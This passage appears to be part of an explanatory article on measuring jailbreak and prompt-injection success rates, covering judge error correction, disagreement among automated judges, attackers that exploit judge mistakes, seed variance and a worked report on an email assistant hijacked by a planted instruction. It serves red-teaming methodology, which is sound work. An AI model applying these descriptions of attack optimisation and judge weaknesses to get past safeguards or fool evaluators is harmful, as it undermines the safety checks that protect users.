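They measure the success rate at a small number of attempts n, then multiply the share of requests still unbroken by (n/N)^α to predict the unbroken share at a larger number N. If 100 attempts break 60% of requests and α is 0.4, the unbroken 40% shrinks to about 16% at 1,000 attempts, for a success rate of 84%. Predictions from 100 attempts to 1,000 had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. However, a Beta distribution assumes that every request will break eventually. In the example above, where half the scenarios never break, it would predict too many successes at very large numbers of attempts.

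The number of attempts can also change which attack looks better. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, simple random changes to a prompt succeeded less often than the trained attacker ADV-LLM on the first attempt, but more often by the fifteenth.

### Attempts that depend on each other

An adaptive attacker's attempts aren't independent, because each result influences the next attempt. If the attacker learns something useful, p rises with further attempts, but if it keeps rewording an idea that can't work, later attempts add less than the formula predicts.

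The formula is still useful as a baseline. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an attacker model that had ten turns to jailbreak a target and get past a monitor, and was told after each turn whether it had done either. The researchers compared its success rate with the rate expected from ten independent repeats of its first turn. In their initial experiments, the adaptive attacker did no better. Simple repetition would have produced any rise in success between the first turn and the tenth, so such a rise would not have shown that the attacker was learning.

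Repeated attempts can also be too similar to count separately. If s of M stored attempts on a scenario succeeded, the chance that a random selection of N of them includes a success is exactly

1 − C(M − s, N) / C(M, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two successes in 20 attempts, five attempts have a 45% chance. But *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that this describes an attacker's chances only if the attempts were really different. In one part of that study, the researchers had sent the same encoded prompt 100 times to a model set to give repeatable replies, so they had in effect made one attempt many times. They recommend reporting the number of distinct replies as a share of attempts, which was 0.97 to 1.00 in their main tests.

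### Correcting for judge error

A judge makes two kinds of mistake. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate a tester observes combines the two:

observed = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

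Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect diagnostic tests since 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

If a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1 counts 30% of replies as successes, the true rate is (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 25%. If it counts 10%, the corrected rate is zero, because the judge would produce that many false successes if every attack had failed. This judge understates true success rates above 50% and overstates those below 50%, which makes well-defended targets look weaker than they are.

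The accuracy of the correction depends on how well the two error rates are estimated. Suppose the judge graded 1,000 replies, and people had labelled 100 real successes and 100 failures to measure its errors. A simple version of Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval of about 18% to 32% around the 25%. The corrected rate of zero would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%.

A judge's error rates on one target may not apply to another. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example of two systems that each fail 50% of the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge overcounts failures for one system and undercounts them for the other, so the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%.

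Fiedler (2026) shows in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the correction can make this worse. It divides any mismatch by TPR − FPR, which is small for a weak judge. In a case study using exam questions, applying the judge's error rates on one model to another favoured the less accurate model with high confidence. Testers who compare two targets should therefore measure the judge's errors on each.

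The formula also applies only to single verdicts, not to scenarios that count as broken after any success. In those scenarios, each attempt adds another chance of a false success, so more attempts inflate the scenario-level rate even when the judge is nearly always right. False successes could have built up this way when GPTFuzzer tested a template on 100 questions.

### Program checks, model judges and people

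Program checks like AgentDojo's avoid many of these errors, but they are only as reliable as their rules. Many jailbreak studies use a program that searches replies for refusal phrases and counts everything else as a success, including jokes and nonsense. Model judges can grade open-ended replies, but they may differ on what counts as harm.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) measured these differences in *What Counts as Attack Success?* by giving the same replies to eight automated judges from published work. The replies came from GCG attacks on two small Llama models, with 520 harmful requests each. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 replies and found 48 successes, or 4.6%. The table shows four of the judges, with success rates calculated from their errors.

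| Judge | Successes missed, of 48 | Failures counted as successes, of 992 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI's moderation filter missed nearly three-quarters of the successes, but its total was closer to the human total than Llama Guard's because it also marked a similar number of failures as successes. Similar totals are therefore weak evidence that a judge agrees with people. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that people marked 136 of 300 replies as unsafe and GPT-4o marked 150, but these totals don't show how often they marked the same ones.

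Some disagreements came from different definitions. The moderation filter has no category for misinformation, so it missed most of the successful requests for fake news. Others were errors, such as flagging a refusal because it mentioned a bomb. The choice of judge could also reverse a conclusion. Llama 2 appeared more vulnerable than Llama 3 under the HarmBench classifier (4.4% against 1.9%) but less vulnerable under the moderation filter (3.5% against 7.7%), and the human labels showed little difference. The HarmBench gap wasn't statistically significant after Wan and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

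The success rate also depends on the score at which a reply counts as a successful attack. When a judge scored replies from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Yet of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse agreement. The researchers compared four judges with human labels for 6,642 replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless replies, the judges were only slightly more accurate than chance.

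The finding is less general than the title suggests, because people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already marked as harmful. This excluded most of the obvious refusals, which any judge would get right. In Wan and colleagues' study, all eight judges agreed on all but 112 of the 1,040 replies. A judge can therefore be accurate on a whole test and still be unreliable on the replies that decide the success rate.

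*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) reports strong agreement between people and a panel of three model judges, based on 2,100 human labels for 600 replies. The mix of easy and difficult replies may also explain this more favourable result.

### How an attacker learns the judge's mistakes

An automated attacker keeps whatever scores well, including failed attacks that the judge wrongly counts as successes. Suppose an attacker tries 1,000 attacks, of which ten really work, and the judge again has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1. The judge will approve about nine of the working attacks and 99 of the others, so about 92% of the attacks that earn a reward are failures. If the judge's mistakes follow a pattern, such as approving any reply with a certain format, the attacker will learn to produce that pattern through selection alone,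 without any intention to deceive the judge.

The Coin Flip study found signs of this in published attacks. One method, GCG-REINFORCE, uses a judge's score to improve its attacks. Another, best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. Across several attacks, human labellers didn't consistently find the replies more harmful after further optimisation. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of apparent successes that people confirmed. That correction doesn't account for real successes that the judge missed, and the number missed may differ between attacks.

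Program checks have the same problem if their rules are loose. Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, searched for prompt injections against an agent running GPT-4o-mini, using security rules to flag suspicious behaviour. Between 70% and 90% of the flagged cases were false alarms. When the researchers changed only the rewards, adding bonuses meant to guide the search towards real attacks, the search produced 18 flagged cases and no verified attacks. A verified attack required an injection in untrusted text, followed immediately by a successful dangerous action.

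The final figures should therefore come from a different judge than the one that guided the attacker. But a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. In the Coin Flip study, one judge's accuracy was 54% overall but 17% on replies that the other three had all misjudged. Chouldechova and colleagues found that using a separate scorer to choose the best reply lowered the success rate only modestly, but that scorer had the same kind of training as the final judge.

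People therefore need to check a sample of the verdicts, including apparent failures as well as apparent successes.

### Repeating attacks and runs

*Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues, 2025) measures how reliably individual attacks work. The researchers had GPT-4o write 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times against an application that also used GPT-4o. Most attacks rarely worked, but some worked much more often.

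Two attackers with the same average success rate can differ greatly in how reliably each attack works. One attacker's attacks might each work 10% of the time, while a tenth of another's always work and the rest never do. Both have a 10% success rate on one try, but the second attacker's successes are much more useful to someone who wants to reuse an attack, or to a developer who needs to reproduce a failure and check that a fix worked.

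Freenor and colleagues also used the repeated measurements to improve the attacker. They showed a model pairs of similar attacks with very different success rates and asked it to add instructions that would favour the better kind. This worked better than using pairs in which one attack had succeeded and the other failed on a single try. Even 50 runs leave some uncertainty, since five successes, for example, are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 21%. GPT-4o was also the judge, so an attack could score consistently well by exploiting a mistake the judge keeps making.

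The judge's verdicts can also vary. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) counted a jailbreak as successful only if a judge called it harmful ten times in a row. This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when they turned off the randomness in the judge's answers, but doing so makes verdicts repeatable, not necessarily correct.

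The stricter rule can also be wrong, because a judge that recognises a real success 98% of the time would do so ten times in a row only 82% of the time. The exact size of the fall is uncertain too, because the evaluation set had only ten prompts.

Changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, can change the results of a search. Bhatt and colleagues used Go-Explore, an algorithm that stores the situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. They compared two ways of deciding whether a situation was new, one based only on the tools the agent had used and the other also on the user's messages. They ran each with five seeds, and the number of flagged cases per run ranged from 0 to 16. The average was 1.8 using tools alone and 4.6 when messages were included.

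Bhatt and colleagues describe this as an eightfold spread due to the seed, although 16 is only about 3.5 times the average of 4.6. The more detailed version's advantage came from one seed, which produced the 16 cases. The other four averaged 1.75, almost the same as the simpler version. Anyone who had tried only the first seed would have concluded that the extra detail helped a great deal.

The researchers suggest that averages stabilized after three or four seeds in their setup. But results for the more detailed version had a standard deviation of 6.0, so an average over four seeds would have a standard error of 3.0, which is larger than the difference between the two versions.

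### Conditions for comparing two rates

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The two rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and the test must measure those quantities accurately. They liken a violation of the first to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. For red-teaming, the conditions come down to keeping five things the same:

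- **Goals.** Both attackers should pursue the same goals, and achieving them should really be a failure. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten "harmful" political requests from an earlier study and found that answering them would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case.
- **Success criterion.** The definition, judge and cutoff should match, and testers should check the judge's errors on each target and attack.
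- **Budget.** This includes attempts, computing time and any training or practice before the test.
- **Access.** The attackers should see the same feedback and control the same text.
- **Selection rule.** Testers may count any success in k attempts, only the last attempt, or the best attack chosen afterwards, and these give different rates.

The selection rule can greatly affect an attack's reported success rate. In one published comparison, an attack that varies a model's text-generation settings had an 89% success rate on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG. The researchers generated 392 replies to each request for the first attack and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, but generated only one reply per request for GCG. If each reply had a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 replies would include at least one harmful reply 98% of the time.

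Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B plain requests with no jailbreak, repeating each one 50 times with sampling set to be very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on that model with about the same number of attempts, though with a different judge. Repeating the plain request is therefore a useful control, because it shows how much of a success rate comes from repetition alone.

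*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison. Every method faced the same cases and judges, started in a fresh test environment, and was limited to 500,000 input tokens, 50,000 output tokens and ten minutes per attack. After the search, each method wrote one attack for each new case without feedback. The methods could use different numbers of queries during the search, so the researchers report each method's query count next to its success rate. By contrast, the 84% for GPT-Red and 13% for people come from tests that differed in access and preparation, and possibly in the selection rule.

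One verified attack is enough to show that a weakness exists, but a result with no successes is harder to interpret. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly such a result favours one possible failure rate over another. No failures in 520 independent prompts favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but favours 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3, so the test provides almost no information about failures that rare.

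A skilled attacker can provide much stronger evidence, but only if it succeeds more often against unsafe systems than safe ones. By Kaur's method, if an attacker breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that a system is safe by nine. If it breaks 90% of both, its failure provides no evidence, despite its high success rate.

### A worked report

This invented test shows how a tester could report these details for the email assistant that reads the gardening newsletter. The attacker has ten attempts at each of 100 scenarios, and the tester repeats the whole search with three seeds.

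| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| Target | Named model version, with the product's safeguards on |
| Goals | 100 scenarios with 20 attacker goals, none used to develop the attacker |
| Success criterion | The agent carries out the planted instruction and doesn't mention it to the user; a program checks the action and a model judges the reply |
| Access | The attacker controls the body of one email and sees the agent's final reply |
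| Budget | 10 attempts per scenario in each of 3 runs, or 3,000 attempts; no training on this target |
| Selection rule | A scenario is broken if any of its 10 attempts succeeds; all 10 take place even after a success |
| Judge's errors in a pilot test | Recognised 45 of 50 successes (TPR 0.9) and wrongly approved 4 of 200 failures (FPR 0.02) |
| Success rate per attempt | 192 of 3,000 observed (6.4%); 5.0% after correction, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 7% |
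| Human review | People confirmed 135 of the 192 apparent successes and found 1 success in a random 200 apparent failures |
| Scenarios broken, by the judge's verdicts | 36%, 32% and 40% in the three runs |
| Scenarios broken, confirmed by people | 22%, 17% and 27%, an average of 22% |
| Confirmed in at least one run (30 attempts) | 34% |
| Repeatability | One confirmed attack per broken scenario, run 20 more times: median success rate 30% |
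| Coverage | 9 of 34 listed techniques produced a confirmed success |

The judge marked only 2% of failed attempts as successes, but relying on its verdicts raised the average share of broken scenarios from a confirmed 22% to 36%. If every attempt had the same 5% chance of success, ten attempts would break about 40% of scenarios, so the confirmed successes must be concentrated in the more vulnerable scenarios. The confirmed rate also varied by ten percentage points between runs, so another attacker that broke 27% of these scenarios in a single run wouldn't necessarily be better.
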